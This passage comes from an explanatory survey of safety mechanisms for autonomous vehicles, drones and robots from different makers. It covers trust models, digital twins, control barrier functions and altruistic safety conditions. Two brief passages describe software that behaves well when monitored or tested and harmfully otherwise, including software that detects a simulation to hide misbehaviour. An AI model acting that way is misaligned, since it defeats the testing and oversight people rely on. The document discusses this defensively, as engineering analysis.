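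Zhang built two tools for such checks. One examines all possible runs of a program in advance, but large programs have too many states for it. The other, AMOEBA-RT, watches a single run as it happens. Zhang tried it on a program that passes data from a writer to a reader and can switch between two ways of doing so. The reader must empty the old buffer before switching, or it will lose data. With a check for this in place, AMOEBA-RT reported no errors. When Zhang partly removed the check, the tool found errors in some runs. AMOEBA-RT slowed the program by less than 1%.

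The errors appeared in only some runs, so an engineer who watched a few good ones might have missed the fault. A tool that watches a program as it runs may detect a problem only after it has caused damage. Zhang gives the example of leaked secrets, which nobody can take back.

### From video streams to ecosystems

The video example has a single manager that every machine obeys, which makes it a directed system in Maier's terms. Four vehicles from different makers at an intersection have no such manager, and none has to accept another's instruction to pause. Zhang describes an alternative by Kulkarni and colleagues, in which messages spread from one machine to its neighbours and each machine pauses only while its own part is changing. This avoids a central planner, but it minimises pauses only along a given route and does not search for the best route overall. It also still relies on every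 machine to cooperate.

Engineers also have to list the parts, dependencies, possible changes and their costs during development. They could do this for seven video components. With 30 components there would be more than a billion possible configurations, although the constraints might rule out most of them. In an ecosystem, the list would be incomplete because an unplanned member could arrive during a change. For example, an unknown decoder might advertise support for 128-bit packets but fail to handle them.

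The most important difference is what "safe" means. *Enabling Safe Dynamic Component-Based Software Adaptation* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2005) aims to make changes "safe with respect to system consistency". A consistent system loses no data and leaves no part waiting for something that will never come. Consistency is worth guaranteeing, and an inconsistent controller could hurt somebody, but a consistent controller can also hurt somebody.

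The two lorries travel 10 metres apart at 25 metres per second and brake equally hard. Pausing the rear lorry's braking software for half a second to replace it at a safe moment could satisfy both of Zhang and colleagues' conditions. No message would be lost, and every part would have the others it depends on. But if the front lorry braked at the start of the pause, the rear lorry would need a gap of 12.5 metres to avoid hitting it. A 10-metre gap allows a delay of at most 0.4 seconds.

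Physical changes also usually happen in stages. A lorry that widens its gap from 10 metres to 78 passes through every distance in between. If the plan fails halfway, the lorry cannot instantly return to its original gap, whereas software can instantly return to an earlier state. To apply the 2004 definition to a platoon, engineers would therefore have to include stopping distances among the global invariants and check them throughout the manoeuvre, as well as in the configurations before and after it.

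## How can members adjust their precautions to how far they trust each other?

Four vehicles from different makers at an intersection have no manager to plan their moves, so each has to decide how careful to be around the others. Assuming the worst of every stranger wastes space and time, as the 78-metre gap between lorries did, but trusting everything a stranger transmits could be fatal. Halasz and Buhnova propose that each member keep a trust value, from 0 to 1, for how far it expects each other member it meets to behave safely, and take more precautions when that value is lower.

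### Why strangers are hard to judge

Halasz and Buhnova start from five problems, which they illustrate with vehicles. One is judging another vehicle's intent. Suppose car B reports the wrong speed to car A as they approach a junction. A can't tell from the message whether B has a broken sensor or somebody has programmed B to hit A. If the sensor is broken, A can slow down and let B go ahead, but if B is programmed to hit A, slowing down may not prevent the crash.

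A member may also behave differently when others are watching. Several carmakers have sold vehicles with software that detected an emissions test and changed how the engine ran during the test. A car could similarly drive well while its neighbours monitored it and dangerously once they stopped. Telling a car that it is misbehaving might help it correct a fault, but it is therefore risky because it would also warn an attacker.

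Members will inevitably trust each other too much or too little, and both mistakes cause harm. A car that fails to recognise an attacker may end up in a head-on collision. A car that wrongly suspects its neighbour may brake more than it needs to and delay everyone at the junction, and the neighbour may still be distrusted in later encounters.

One member's precautions can also trigger another's. In one example, car E speeds up to overtake car F. F's software classifies this as an attack and makes F speed up too. E's software classifies that as an attack and makes E slow down. F then returns to its original speed, E speeds up to overtake again, and the cycle repeats. In a larger group, such reactions could escalate until all the cars stop.

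The last problem is compatibility, since some members lack safety functions that others rely on. In the conference talk *Trust Management in Digital Ecosystems*, Halasz and Buhnova (2023) suggested that vehicles could download missing safeguards when they enter a city or a motorway. That would not work for human drivers, whom the earlier paper treats as members with no compatibility.

### From a trust value to a precaution

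In the proposed system, a trust model calculates a value for how far a member should trust another, using the member's own sensor readings and the other's reputation. A safety module looks up this value in a decision tree, which specifies the precautions and features for each level of trust. Precautions include slowing down or keeping a greater distance. Features are things the member offers to others, such as details of its planned route. The safety module switches the precautions and features on or off and sends the trust value to other members to use in their own calculations, and then the process repeats.

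Buhnova (2022), in *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything*, calls the result of a member's own experience direct trust, and the result of other members' opinions indirect trust. A simple way to combine them is a weighted average:

T = wD + (1 − w)R

where D is direct trust, R is reputation, and w is the weight given to direct experience. If D is 0.8, R is 0.5 and w is 0.6, the trust value T is 0.68. When two vehicles have never met and are still too far apart to observe each other, w has to be 0, and T depends entirely on what others have reported.

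Halasz and Buhnova treat the trust model as a black box, so any formula will do if its output is finer than "trust" or "don't trust". With a yes-or-no output, a small error near the boundary changes every precaution at once, whereas calculating 0.55 instead of 0.6 changes little. This is a good argument about small errors, but a finer output doesn't help when an attacker has behaved well enough to earn a 0.9.

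Some precautions also have no useful halfway setting. The two lorries, for example, could drive 10 metres apart with a working radio link but needed 78 metres without one. If the rear lorry set its gap in proportion to a trust value of 0.9, it would follow at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 78, or about 17 metres. This is further than necessary while the radio works. If the radio fails and both lorries brake at 6 metres per second squared, the rear lorry still hits the front one at 6 metres per second, the same speed as from a 10-metre gap. It would be better to use the trust value to choose between the two original gaps, each of which is safe under known conditions.

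### Two cars approaching each other

Halasz and Buhnova work through an example in which car A meets a malicious car B coming the other way. A's trust in B starts fairly high and falls as B's malicious behaviour becomes more obvious.

| A's trust in B | What A does |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Moves to the right side of the road and tells B that it is doing so |
| 0.4 | Slows down and looks for the course with the least risk of collision |
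| 0.2 | Lets an active collision-avoidance system take control and keep a safe distance |

In the reverse example, B is harmless, but A wrongly starts with a trust value of 0.2, so its collision-avoidance system is already in control. B detects this and drives more cautiously, which raises A's trust to 0.5. The cars share more information, and the value reaches 0.9 by the time they meet. Both keep to the right and speed up. Afterwards, each stores its final value for the other and passes it on, so future meetings start from a better estimate.

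The numbers are illustrative. The first version of the example has a weakness at its first step because, at 0.7, A tells B where A is going, which would help B if B were trying to hit A.

There may also be too little time for trust to fall. Suppose two cars, A and B, are 140 metres apart and travelling towards each other, each at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h). They will meet in five seconds. If A brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs two seconds and 14 metres to stop, during which B covers 28 metres. A therefore has to start braking when the cars are at least 42 metres apart, which leaves the trust model three and a half seconds to detect the danger. Even then, A will only have stopped by the time B reaches it, and would need room to steer to avoid the crash.

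The recovery from 0.2 depends on how each car interprets the other's caution. B responded to A's avoidance by driving more carefully, and A took this as a good sign. In the overtaking example, each car took the other's reaction as a threat. Suppose two cars start with a trust value of 0.4, where 0.5 is neutral. If caution reassures them and the distance from 0.5 halves at each step, the values rise to 0.45 and then 0.475. If caution alarms them and the distance grows by half at each step, the values fall to 0.35, 0.275 and 0.16. Using finer values or recalculating them faster does not determine which of these happens. Halasz and Buhnova suggest that fresh reports from other members might break such a loop, which would require a third vehicle with a better view.

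### A simpler alternative: the backup controller

The Simplex architecture is a well-known way for control engineers to protect a machine from its own complicated software. It gives the machine a complex controller for normal operation, a simple one for critical situations, and a decision module that switches between them. For example, a drone might normally fly using a neural network, but switch to a short, well-tested program that makes it hover and land if it gets too close to a wall.

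Halasz and Buhnova argue that Simplex is not designed for uncertain situations. Because it has only two settings, a mistaken switch has a large effect. Several machines that use it could also keep triggering each other's simple controllers.

Simplex has an advantage that Halasz and Buhnova do not discuss. Its decision module can rely on distances and speeds that the machine measures for itself, without having to estimate anyone's intentions. Engineers can also check a simple controller much more thoroughly than a trust model that takes in reports from strangers. The two ideas could be combined, so that the trust value determines how much room the complex controller normally leaves and the simple controller can take over at any level of trust. Halasz and Buhnova's design is compatible with this, since it keeps some precautions available even at the highest level.

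### Running a copy of the other member

*Conceptual Framework for Adaptive Safety in Autonomous Ecosystems* (Halasz and Buhnova, 2023) proposes calculating the trust value using a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular machine or program that can be run to predict what the original will do. The method is meant mainly for programs from other companies that a machine loads while it is operating.

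Buhnova gives the example of a car that downloads software at a motorway entrance to coordinate its driving in a platoon. The car could first run the software's twin through simulated emergencies. If the twin braked late in some of them, the trust value would fall, and the decision tree might let the software suggest a speed but not control the brakes.

Machines can also exchange twins when they meet. In another of Buhnova's examples, one drone requests a second drone's twin, checks it for harmful actions, and then compares the second drone's flight with the twin's predictions. The first drone reports any difference to an authority that tracks reputations.

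Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica (2023) designed such a twin in *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety*. It consists of 23 states, such as turning left, braking in an emergency and keeping a distance, with rules for moving between them. A drone that matches its twin has done what it announced, but the announced plan could still be dangerous. The twin therefore also has to include safety rules, such as staying at least 40 metres from other drones. If a drone deviates from its twin's behaviour, its neighbour avoids it, slows down or stops.

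The obvious weakness is that the member under suspicion supplies the twin. A dishonest maker could supply a harmless twin with a dangerous drone, and comparing the two would reveal this only once the drone misbehaved. If that happened when two drones were 40 metres apart and flying towards each other at 10 metres per second each, they would have two seconds before they collided. Slides from Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, list the match between a program and its twin as one of this method's challenges. Honest members take a risk too. Halasz and Buhnova warn that a shared model could show an attacker where its owner is vulnerable.

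### Two robots carrying one load

Digital twins are more useful to a group if somebody runs them together. *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots* (Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur, 2022) describes two robots of different types that are carrying a load when an obstacle approaches. Neither can safely dodge it alone, so they have to agree on a manoeuvre.

In the proposed method, each robot sends models of its behaviour and its current sensor data to a cloud computer, which simulates both robots faster than real time and works out a range of actions that should be safe for the pair. Each robot receives the result but makes the final decision itself, because conditions may have changed in the meantime. Every range also includes emergency responses in case another obstacle suddenly appears.

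Simulating the robots jointly could catch harmful combinations like the one in the oncoming-cars example. But it requires both owners to share models with the same cloud computer, and a connection fast enough to return an answer before the obstacle arrives.

Simulating a program faster than real time also brings back the problem of behaviour that changes under observation. The program might pass through the same state more often than it could in the real world, detect from this that it was in a simulation, and hide its harmful behaviour. Engineers can disguise the passage of time, but that takes a lot of computing power. Cioroaica and colleagues would instead simulate simplified models, each covering a single aspect of the software, such as its timing or its messages. These run faster and give the software less chance to detect the test, but they might leave out the harmful behaviour.

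If a robot controlled by AI that learns stops matching its twin, it can be hard to tell whether it has found a better way to do its job or somebody has tampered with it.

### Declared goals and hidden ones

Members often form coalitions for a shared benefit while also competing. *Goals within Trust-based Digital Ecosystems*, by Cioroaica, Purohit and colleagues, describes a company that claims to cooperate but supplies platooning software with a logic bomb, harmful code that stays inactive until a particular event triggers it. The software could then make a lorry accelerate or brake suddenly and cause several crashes.

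They sort goals into three levels to help expose such attacks, and pair the goals with "anti-goals", their harmful opposites. A strategic goal might be to cut carbon emissions from road freight. A supporting tactical goal is to form platoons, and an operational goal is to keep each platoon stable as its speed changes. An investigator works upwards from the damage. Sudden acceleration shows what the attack did, a pattern across several programs shows how it worked, and the strategic level may show why somebody wanted it.

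Comparing the behaviour of several lorries can help distinguish a fault from an attack. One lorry that accelerates without reason may have a fault, but if every lorry with the same supplier's software does so on the same signal, an attack is more likely. Gathering this evidence would usually take much longer than the few seconds before a collision, so the evidence is more useful for correcting reputations afterwards than for deciding when to brake.

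An action taken for good reasons can also look like a broken promise. *Ethical Evolution of Networked Systems* proposes machines that go beyond their usual limits to help others in danger. Suppose a drone comes within 40 metres of another to make way for a rescue helicopter. The second drone would see the first depart from its twin and might trust it less, even though the breach made the group safer. A trust model would need some way to recognise justified breaches, or it would discourage behaviour that sometimes protects the group.

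### What researchers have tested

The 2022 proposal was a position paper, and Halasz and Buhnova planned to complete the design and then test it on real cases with car companies. Their colleagues' work on twins was at a similar stage. Iqbal and colleagues worked through a drone delivery scenario on paper but did not measure results, and the method for robots had not yet had a feasibility study.

Two years later, *Achieving Adaptive Safety via Trust Building in Autonomous Ecosystems* (2024) still described its contribution as a path towards a method. *A Trust Governance Architecture for Ethical-Aware Autonomous Systems in Smart Ecosystems* (2026) proposes control loops for each member and for the whole ecosystem. It appeared in a conference session for new ideas.

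Researchers have tested parts of the approach in simulations. Masaryk University's *Trust Management between Systems* describes a 2025 model in which drones in a delivery swarm share predictions of their behaviour. Machine-learning programs estimate how well the drones coordinate, then classify each one as trusted or malicious. The researchers tested the model against several kinds of attack on trust. The classification is based on a graded estimate, but it still has only two categories, which Halasz and Buhnova wanted to avoid.

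*TRIBES* (2026) found that digital twins could detect compromised drones in a simulated swarm with high accuracy and few false alarms, even when attackers jammed signals or created fake identities. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed* (2025) presents a method that estimates how trustworthy each aircraft in a group is and gives more weight to data from the more trustworthy ones. In simulated case studies, the method improved surveillance and identified malicious members.

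These results make the trust model easier to understand, but they provide little evidence about the decision tree, because detecting a bad drone and choosing a safe response to it are different tasks. A test of the full proposal would compare collisions and delays under trust-based and fixed precautions, including cases in which the trust values were wrong.

### What false reports could do

Sharing trust values lets members warn each other about a dangerous vehicle before they meet it, but it also lets attackers influence vehicles they have never met. Buhnova describes bad-mouthing, in which a group of members gives bad reports about a good member, and ballot-stuffing, in which the group gives good reports about a bad member.

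New members are the easiest targets for false reports. Suppose reputation is the plain average of all reports. A newcomer has two honest reports of 0.9, and then three attackers each report 0. Its reputation drops to 0.36, below the level at which car A slowed down in the example. A vehicle with 20 honest reports of 0.9 would fall below that level only after more than 25 false ones.

A single member can also cheat. In an on-off attack, it behaves badly only now and then, so a car that drove safely in 19 meetings and dangerously in the twentieth could still have an average of 0.95. In whitewashing, a member with a bad reputation leaves and returns under a new identity. If newcomers start at 0.5, a car whose reputation has fallen to 0.2 gains 0.3 by returning as one. Starting everyone at 0.2 would remove the incentive but would treat every honest newcomer as a likely attacker. Buhnova notes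 that newcomers may already struggle to earn enough trust to take part fully.

Members could give less weight to reports from those they distrust, but that offers little protection among strangers. A central authority could check the reports, but if it broke down or came under attack, trust throughout the ecosystem could collapse.

A safer rule would let outside reports add precautions but never remove those based on a vehicle's own sensors. This would make ballot-stuffing much less effective. Bad-mouthing would still work, and a company could use it to slow down a competitor's vans. False reports could also make enough vehicles stop for each other at a junction to block an ambulance, as the waiting taxis did in San Francisco.

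### What a distrusted member loses

When trust in a member falls, the others share less with it. This may protect them, but it can make the distrusted member less safe. Suppose the rear lorry in the 10-metre convoy reports a strange speed, and the front lorry's software, to prevent a crash, stops sending it braking warnings. If the front lorry then brakes hard, the rear one gets no warning and hits it, just as if the radio had failed. The front lorry should keep sending warnings at least until the gap is long enough for the rear lorry to brake in time without them.

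Halasz and Buhnova recognise part of this problem. They point out that disconnecting a computer can make a network safer, but ignoring a robot or a car may cause more problems than it solves, because it is still physically there. They would keep some contact with distrusted members, mainly so that others can continue learning about them.

Engineers could also restrict only some kinds of communication with a distrusted car. It might lose the right to join a platoon or ask other cars to give way, since both let it influence their movements. It could still receive warnings about braking and obstacles. An attacker might misuse the warnings, but at close range its own sensors would already show it much of the same information.

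Restrictions on the member itself are harder to justify. Buhnova suggests that an authority could limit what a member may do once its reputation falls below some threshold. If the authority held a suspect car to 50 km/h on a motorway where others drive at 90, the car could do less damage in an attack, but its passengers would be more likely to be hit from behind. They may not know that anything is wrong with the car, and the suspicion may be mistaken. The definition of safety that Halasz and Buhnova adopted covers an application "and its parts", which would include this car.

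Buhnova recommends restricting functions gradually, in case the judgement is wrong, and collecting evidence so that the authority can correct its mistakes. Newcomers and human drivers would need that protection most, because either could be restricted without having done anything dangerous. A newcomer has no record to raise its trust value, and a human driver has no twin.

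## How can one member give up safety margin to protect another?

A trust value helps a member decide how careful to be around others. But two members that trust each other completely may not have enough space for both to keep the safety margin they want. Control engineers have worked out how one can give up some of its margin to the other and still meet its own safety requirement. Their method builds on a formula that limits how fast a machine may approach danger.

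### Slowing down as danger gets closer

A control barrier function measures a machine's safety margin. It uses the machine's state to calculate a number h, which is zero or positive when the machine is safe and negative when it isn't. For a warehouse robot that must stay at least one metre from a wall, h could be the distance to the wall in metres minus one, so h would be 4 when the robot is 5 metres away.

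To keep h from becoming negative, engineers limit how fast it may fall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in its safe set if h never falls at the very edge, where h = 0. Some later methods required h never to fall anywhere, which would stop the robot from approaching the wall at all. The modern condition is more permissive:

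ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is 5 metres away, 1 metre per second at 3 metres, and 0.1 metres per second at 1.2 metres. Its speed limit falls to zero at the one-metre line.

A safety filter applies this condition by changing the robot's planned action as little as possible. If the robot is 3 metres from the wall and plans to approach at 0.8 metres per second, the filter does nothing. If it plans to approach at 1.5 metres per second, the filter reduces the speed to 1 metre per second.

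The formula works only if the machine can always satisfy it. The car described earlier is 20 metres behind a stationary lorry but needs 56 metres to stop. For this car, h would have to be the gap minus the stopping distance, which gives −36 and correctly classifies the car as unsafe.

### Dividing one limit between two robots

Now suppose two robots are driving towards each other, with h equal to the gap between them minus one metre. If the gap is 5 metres and α is still 0.5, they may close it at up to 2 metres per second in total. Each could approach at 1 metre per second, or one could approach at 1.6 and the other at 0.4. Both arrangements are equally safe, although the robot limited to 0.4 has less freedom of movement.

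*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) proves a similar result for vehicles that share their positions and speeds by radio. Any division of the burden keeps them safe if the shares add up to one. The division affects only how far each vehicle may depart from its backup manoeuvre.

However, some robots can't manage the share they receive. For example, a heavily loaded robot may be unable to slow down as quickly as an empty one. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) points out that equal shares assume equally manoeuvrable robots. It bases the shares on how hard each robot can accelerate away from the other, and adjusts any share that a robot could not physically manage. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility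 Allocation* (2026) instead makes one member of each pair responsible for meeting the whole limit. This saves computation but requires a cautious enough estimate of what the other member will do.

Systems that have not coordinated before may have no agreement on how to divide the safety margin. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) describes a method for uncrewed boats in which each boat assumes that every other boat will take the worst possible action. A robot that assumed the other robot might approach at 2 metres per second would have to stand still. The same kind of caution made the lorries keep 78 metres apart.

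### When one member's movement affects another's safety

The two robots share a single limit. The problem is harder when each member has its own limit and the members influence each other's movement. Butler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated two members that start at −0.3 and 0.3 on a line and must each stay within 0.5 of the centre. The simulation has no stated units, but its values can be read as metres and seconds.

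A formation rule pushes the members apart until they are 1.4 metres from each other. Within their limits they can be at most 1 metre apart, so the group goal G conflicts with the member requirements S1 and S2. The rule moves each member outwards at 2.5 times the missing distance per second. At the start they are 0.6 metres apart, which is 0.8 metres too close, so each moves at 2 metres per second. Without correction, both would reach their limits in about 0.14 seconds.

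Each member's safety margin is h = ½(0.5² − x²), where x is its position. This gives 0.08 at both starting positions. Member 2's margin falls as it moves outwards, and member 2's speed depends on member 1's position. Member 1 has to move to change that speed, so it cannot do so instantly. Its input therefore first appears in the second time derivative of member 2's margin.

Butler and Paré (2023), in *Collaborative Safety-Critical Control for Dynamically Coupled Networked Systems*, introduced collaborative control barrier functions to deal with this. In the 2026 version, each member i has a further quantity,

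hᵢ⁺ = ḣᵢ + αhᵢ

where ḣᵢ is the rate of change under a chosen reference input. This measures how much room the member has left under the ordinary barrier condition. The collaborative condition then limits how fast that room may shrink:

ḣᵢ⁺ ≥ −βhᵢ⁺

where β is another positive constant. Both members' inputs appear in this condition, so engineers can calculate what each contributes. A further condition limits how far a member's own input may fall short of the reference input in protecting it.

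Let u₁ and u₂ be the corrections that the members add to the formation rule, with positive numbers meaning movement to the right. At the starting positions, with α and β both 10 and a reference input of zero, member 2's safety condition is

(−4.25u₂ − 6.5) + (−0.75u₁ + 1.5) ≥ 0.

The part containing u₂ is member 2's contribution to its own safety, and the part containing u₁ is member 1's contribution to member 2's safety. If each member corrects its speed by 1.43 towards the centre, member 2 contributes −0.43 and member 1 contributes 0.43, which is just enough to offset this. Member 1 helps because it is still moving left at 0.57 metres per second, and the growing distance between them weakens the push on member 2.

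A member can even depend entirely on its neighbour to stay safe. In another simulation, Butler and colleagues gave only member 2 a limit and only member 1 the ability to correct its movement. Member 1 moved left fast enough to get 1.4 metres away before member 2 reached 0.5. Member 1 must have ended up beyond −0.9, which would have broken the same limit if it had applied to member 1.

When both members can act, they don't need a central controller. Each solves a small problem and exchanges numbers with nearby members. These numbers represent how much of one member's shortfall another is covering, and they add up to zero across the group. The method requires every member's problem to have a solution at all times, which is often too strict a requirement.

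### Asking neighbours for help

In Butler and Paré's original method, each member calculates the most it can do for its own safety. If that is not enough, it explicitly asks its neighbours to cover the shortfall, requesting more from those whose actions affect it most. A neighbour that cannot meet all the requests it receives replies with what it can offer, and the member then asks others.

They tested this on a simulated epidemic in three connected populations, which can be thought of as towns. The towns' safety limits were 10%, 12% and 18% of people infected. Each town could increase its recovery rate by up to 0.75, for example by providing more treatment.

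In this model, if the second and third towns were both at their limits, the first would have to increase its recovery rate by 0.825 to stay at 10%, which it could not do. The second and third towns could therefore meet their own requirements while making it impossible for the first to meet its own. In the simulation, the first town reached its maximum effort, the third then increased its effort on request, and the first stayed within its limit.

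This was an easy case for cooperation, since faster recovery in any town helps all three. Vehicles can receive conflicting requests, as when one neighbour needs a car to move left and another needs it to move right. The proof that the method finds a safe solution requires each member to have at least one direction of action that helps everyone who asked. It also excludes what Butler and Paré call terminally infeasible states, in which no combination of actions satisfies every member's condition. A group in such a state needs a way to rank its rules.

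### Hamilton's rule, from lionesses to robots

Cooperating members also need to decide how much one should give up for another. Biologists have a well-known rule for when evolution favours such sacrifices. In 1963, W. D. Hamilton argued that genes for helping a relative tend to spread when

rB ≥ C

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely they are related. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a lioness feeding her sister's starving cub. This saves one cub, so B is 1. It takes food from her own healthy cub, costing perhaps a quarter of a cub in lost chances of survival, so C is 0.25. With r at 0.5, the benefit counts as 0.5 and outweighs the cost. If her own cub were also close to starving and C were 0.6, the rule would not favour helping.

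Robots have no genes, so Butler and Egerstedt replaced genetic relatedness with the importance of another robot's task divided by the importance of a robot's own task. Unlike relatedness, this ratio can exceed 1. A robot whose task has an importance of 1 would count the progress of a robot whose task has an importance of 3 three times as heavily as its own.

When Butler and Egerstedt simulated two robots swapping places, the less important one backed away from its destination and then took the longer way round. They also simulated eight robots, giving one an importance of 1,000,000, another 1,000 and the rest 1, and the others moved out of the most important robot's way. They proved that robots following the rule make progress in total when each robot's progress is weighted by its importance. With weights as unequal as those in the eight-robot simulation, however, a tiny advance by the most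 important robot can outweigh large setbacks for all the others.

### The altruistic safety condition

Butler and colleagues then applied the rule to safety. They give each member i a weight

wᵢ = ηᵢ/hᵢ

where ηᵢ is a priority that somebody assigns to the member and hᵢ is its safety margin. A member's weight therefore rises as it gets closer to danger. The relatedness of member i to member j is rᵢⱼ = wⱼ/wᵢ.

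Dividing by h also cancels the units in the weighted comparison, so one member's margin can be in metres and another's in percentage points of battery charge. Butler and colleagues don't mention this benefit.

If aⱼᵢuᵢ + bⱼᵢ is the contribution of member i's input to member j's safety condition, then member i has to choose an input for which

Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(aⱼᵢuᵢ + bⱼᵢ) ≥ 0.

The sum covers every member that i affects, including i itself, for which r is 1. A member may therefore act against its own safety condition to some extent, if this helps its neighbours enough. (The paper's verbal explanation of "cost" has the opposite sign from its formula, so this form is the one to rely on.)

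In the simulation, Butler and colleagues set η to 1 for member 1 and 1,000 for member 2. Both margins start at 0.08, so the weights are 1/0.08 = 12.5 and 1,000/0.08 = 12,500. Member 1 has to count member 2's safety 1,000 times as heavily as its own. With the reference input of zero used earlier, member 1's altruistic condition at the start is

(4.25u₁ − 6.5) + 1,000(−0.75u₁ + 1.5) ≥ 0

which simplifies to u₁ ≤ 2.003. The formation rule is moving member 1 left at 2 metres per second, so a correction of 2 would bring it to a stop. Member 1 may slow down or stop, but it can hardly move back towards the centre at all, because that would increase the push on member 2.

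The table shows what this is worth to member 2 at the starting positions.

| Member 1's correction | Member 1's movement | Smallest correction that keeps member 2 safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | Left at 0.57 m/s | 1.43 |
| 2 | None | 1.53 |
| 3 | Right at 1 m/s | 1.71 |

The altruistic condition rules out the last row, where member 2 has to correct by 1.71 because member 1 is retreating towards it. Member 2 can therefore choose from a wider range of safe inputs.

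Butler and colleagues found the same effect over the whole simulation. Member 2 had more safe options than in a run without the altruistic condition, and the difference in behaviour was visible between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. Both members stayed within 0.5 metres of the centre, as their ordinary safety conditions still required after the altruistic condition was added.

Member 1 gave up some of its margin, but S1 and S2 both held throughout. In the earlier examples, by contrast, the convoy's rear lorry broke its 78-metre rule and the fire pump destroyed its bearings. Giving up margin does member 1 no harm in a simulation without errors. In a real machine, the margin also protects against faulty sensors, gusts of wind and late messages, so giving some up probably means accepting a little more risk.

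### Where the weights stop working

The evidence for the altruistic condition consists of proofs and one simulation of two members in one dimension. The main theorem is that the condition never reduces an important member's safe options and can increase them. But the theorem applies only when that member's weight is far greater than the weights of the members around it.

A modest difference in importance may give the more important member no protection. At the starting positions, if member 2's weight were only twice member 1's, the altruistic condition would require member 1 to correct by at least 1.27 and would set no maximum. Member 1 could then retreat at any speed, whatever the effect on member 2. There is a maximum only when the ratio of the weights exceeds about 5.7. At a ratio of 6 the maximum is 10, which is too high to help much, and at 20 it is about 2.2.

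A very large difference causes another problem. Member 1's weight is supposed to rise as its own margin shrinks. But if member 2 stayed at 0.3, member 1's weight would not match member 2's until member 1 was about 0.16 millimetres from its limit. Until then, the altruistic condition would favour member 2, and only the ordinary safety conditions would protect member 1.

At the limit, h is zero and the weight is undefined, as Butler and colleagues acknowledge. Just beyond the limit, the weight has the wrong sign. Suppose a gust pushes member 1 slightly too far, so that its h is −0.001. Its weight becomes −1,000 and its relatedness to member 2 becomes −12.5, so the altruistic condition would reward member 1 for making member 2 less safe. An ordinary barrier function avoids this problem because a negative h makes the condition push the machine back towards safety. The altruistic weights would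 need a separate rule for a member that has already broken its requirement, which is when a group might most need to decide whom to protect.

The altruistic condition also can't give the group any new safe combinations of actions. It adds a restriction, so it can only remove combinations that were previously allowed. Member 2 gains options because member 1 loses some.

Butler and colleagues do not discuss who should set η. They chose values of 1 and 1,000 to demonstrate the effect. In the earlier paper, Butler and Egerstedt assumed that the importance weights were given. In an ecosystem, a haulage company could give its own lorries a priority of 1,000 and make everyone else give way to them. Even an honest authority would have to decide whose safety counts for more, which is a question of fairness as well as engineering.

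### Robots that accept real danger

In a related method, members give up more than spare margin. In *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026) simulated four robots exploring an area with two known hazards. Each robot plans a route that gathers new information, avoids repeating the others' work and limits its expected losses from danger. Danger lowers a route's score but does not rule the route out, so a robot may enter a hazardous area if the team gains enough.

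In one example, Butler, Certório and colleagues gave two robots a value of 40 and the other two a value of 15. The lower-value robots did more of the exploring near the hazards, so the higher-value ones had less need to go there. The researchers compared this altruistic planner with a selfish one in five configurations, running each 50 times. The altruistic planner mapped the area about as well and generally kept the robots further apart. In the high-value and mixed-value configurations, it also reduced the team's total risk, weighted by the value of each robot. The researchers then ran the planner on small wheeled robots.

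The method applies a robot's value twice, first to the robot's own expected losses and then to its whole score when adding up the team's. A given amount of danger to a robot worth 40 therefore counts 40²/15², or about 7 times, as heavily as the same danger to one worth 15, although the first robot is worth less than 3 times as much. An owner who set the values by replacement cost might expose the cheaper robots to more danger than intended.

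For empty robots this is mostly a question of money. If people were on board, lowering the weighted risk could put some of them in more danger than before, like the last lorry's crew in the earlier platoon example.

### Neighbours that don't keep their commitments

All these methods rely on members doing what they agreed to do. A member that has given up margin because a neighbour promised to slow down is at risk if the neighbour's brakes are weaker than it reported. Butler and Paré (2024), in *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems*, calculated how much non-compliance a member can tolerate.

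How much safety margin a member can give up depends on how much capability it held back when it asked for help. If it could contribute 5 units towards its own safety but asked for help as though it could contribute only 3, its neighbours can fall short of that request by up to 2 units in total without putting it in danger. A member that declared its full capability has no margin to give up.

Engineers can adjust this reserve through two settings that determine how close a member gets to its limit before reacting. Butler and Paré compared an early-reacting version with a late-reacting one, using the same three towns. Partway through each simulation, they cut the maximum increase in every town's recovery rate from 0.75 to 0.6. At 0.6, all three towns at full effort can hold infections steady at exactly 10%, which leaves the first town no room for delay. The first town exceeded its 10% limit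 in the late-reacting version but stayed within it in the early-reacting version, where it had already requested more help from the others than it strictly needed.

This simulation tested a sudden loss of capability in every town, including the one that needed help, but not the case where a neighbour could help and failed to. The theorem also covers that case, but only for a given moment and only if the members' effects on each other are known accurately.

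Butler and Paré warn that asking for extra help can also overburden the neighbours while the member that asked leaves its own resources unused. The towns that reacted early coped, but in a larger group requests might pile up, as they did for Waymo's remote assistants in San Francisco.

The 2024 method also doesn't deal with members that deliberately break their commitments, which Butler and Paré left to later work. An attacker could promise a large contribution, wait for its neighbours to give up their margins, and then withdraw it.

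A neighbour may also leave the group, which then loses its contribution. Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026) developed a method for groups whose members join and leave in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*. If a change in membership makes some unsafe behaviour temporarily unavoidable, the method guarantees that the group will recover. They tested it in simulations and on a platoon of miniature race cars. Full-sized vehicles could collide before the group recovered, so engineers would also need to limit how unsafe the group may become in the meantime.

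## How can a group choose which safety rule to break?

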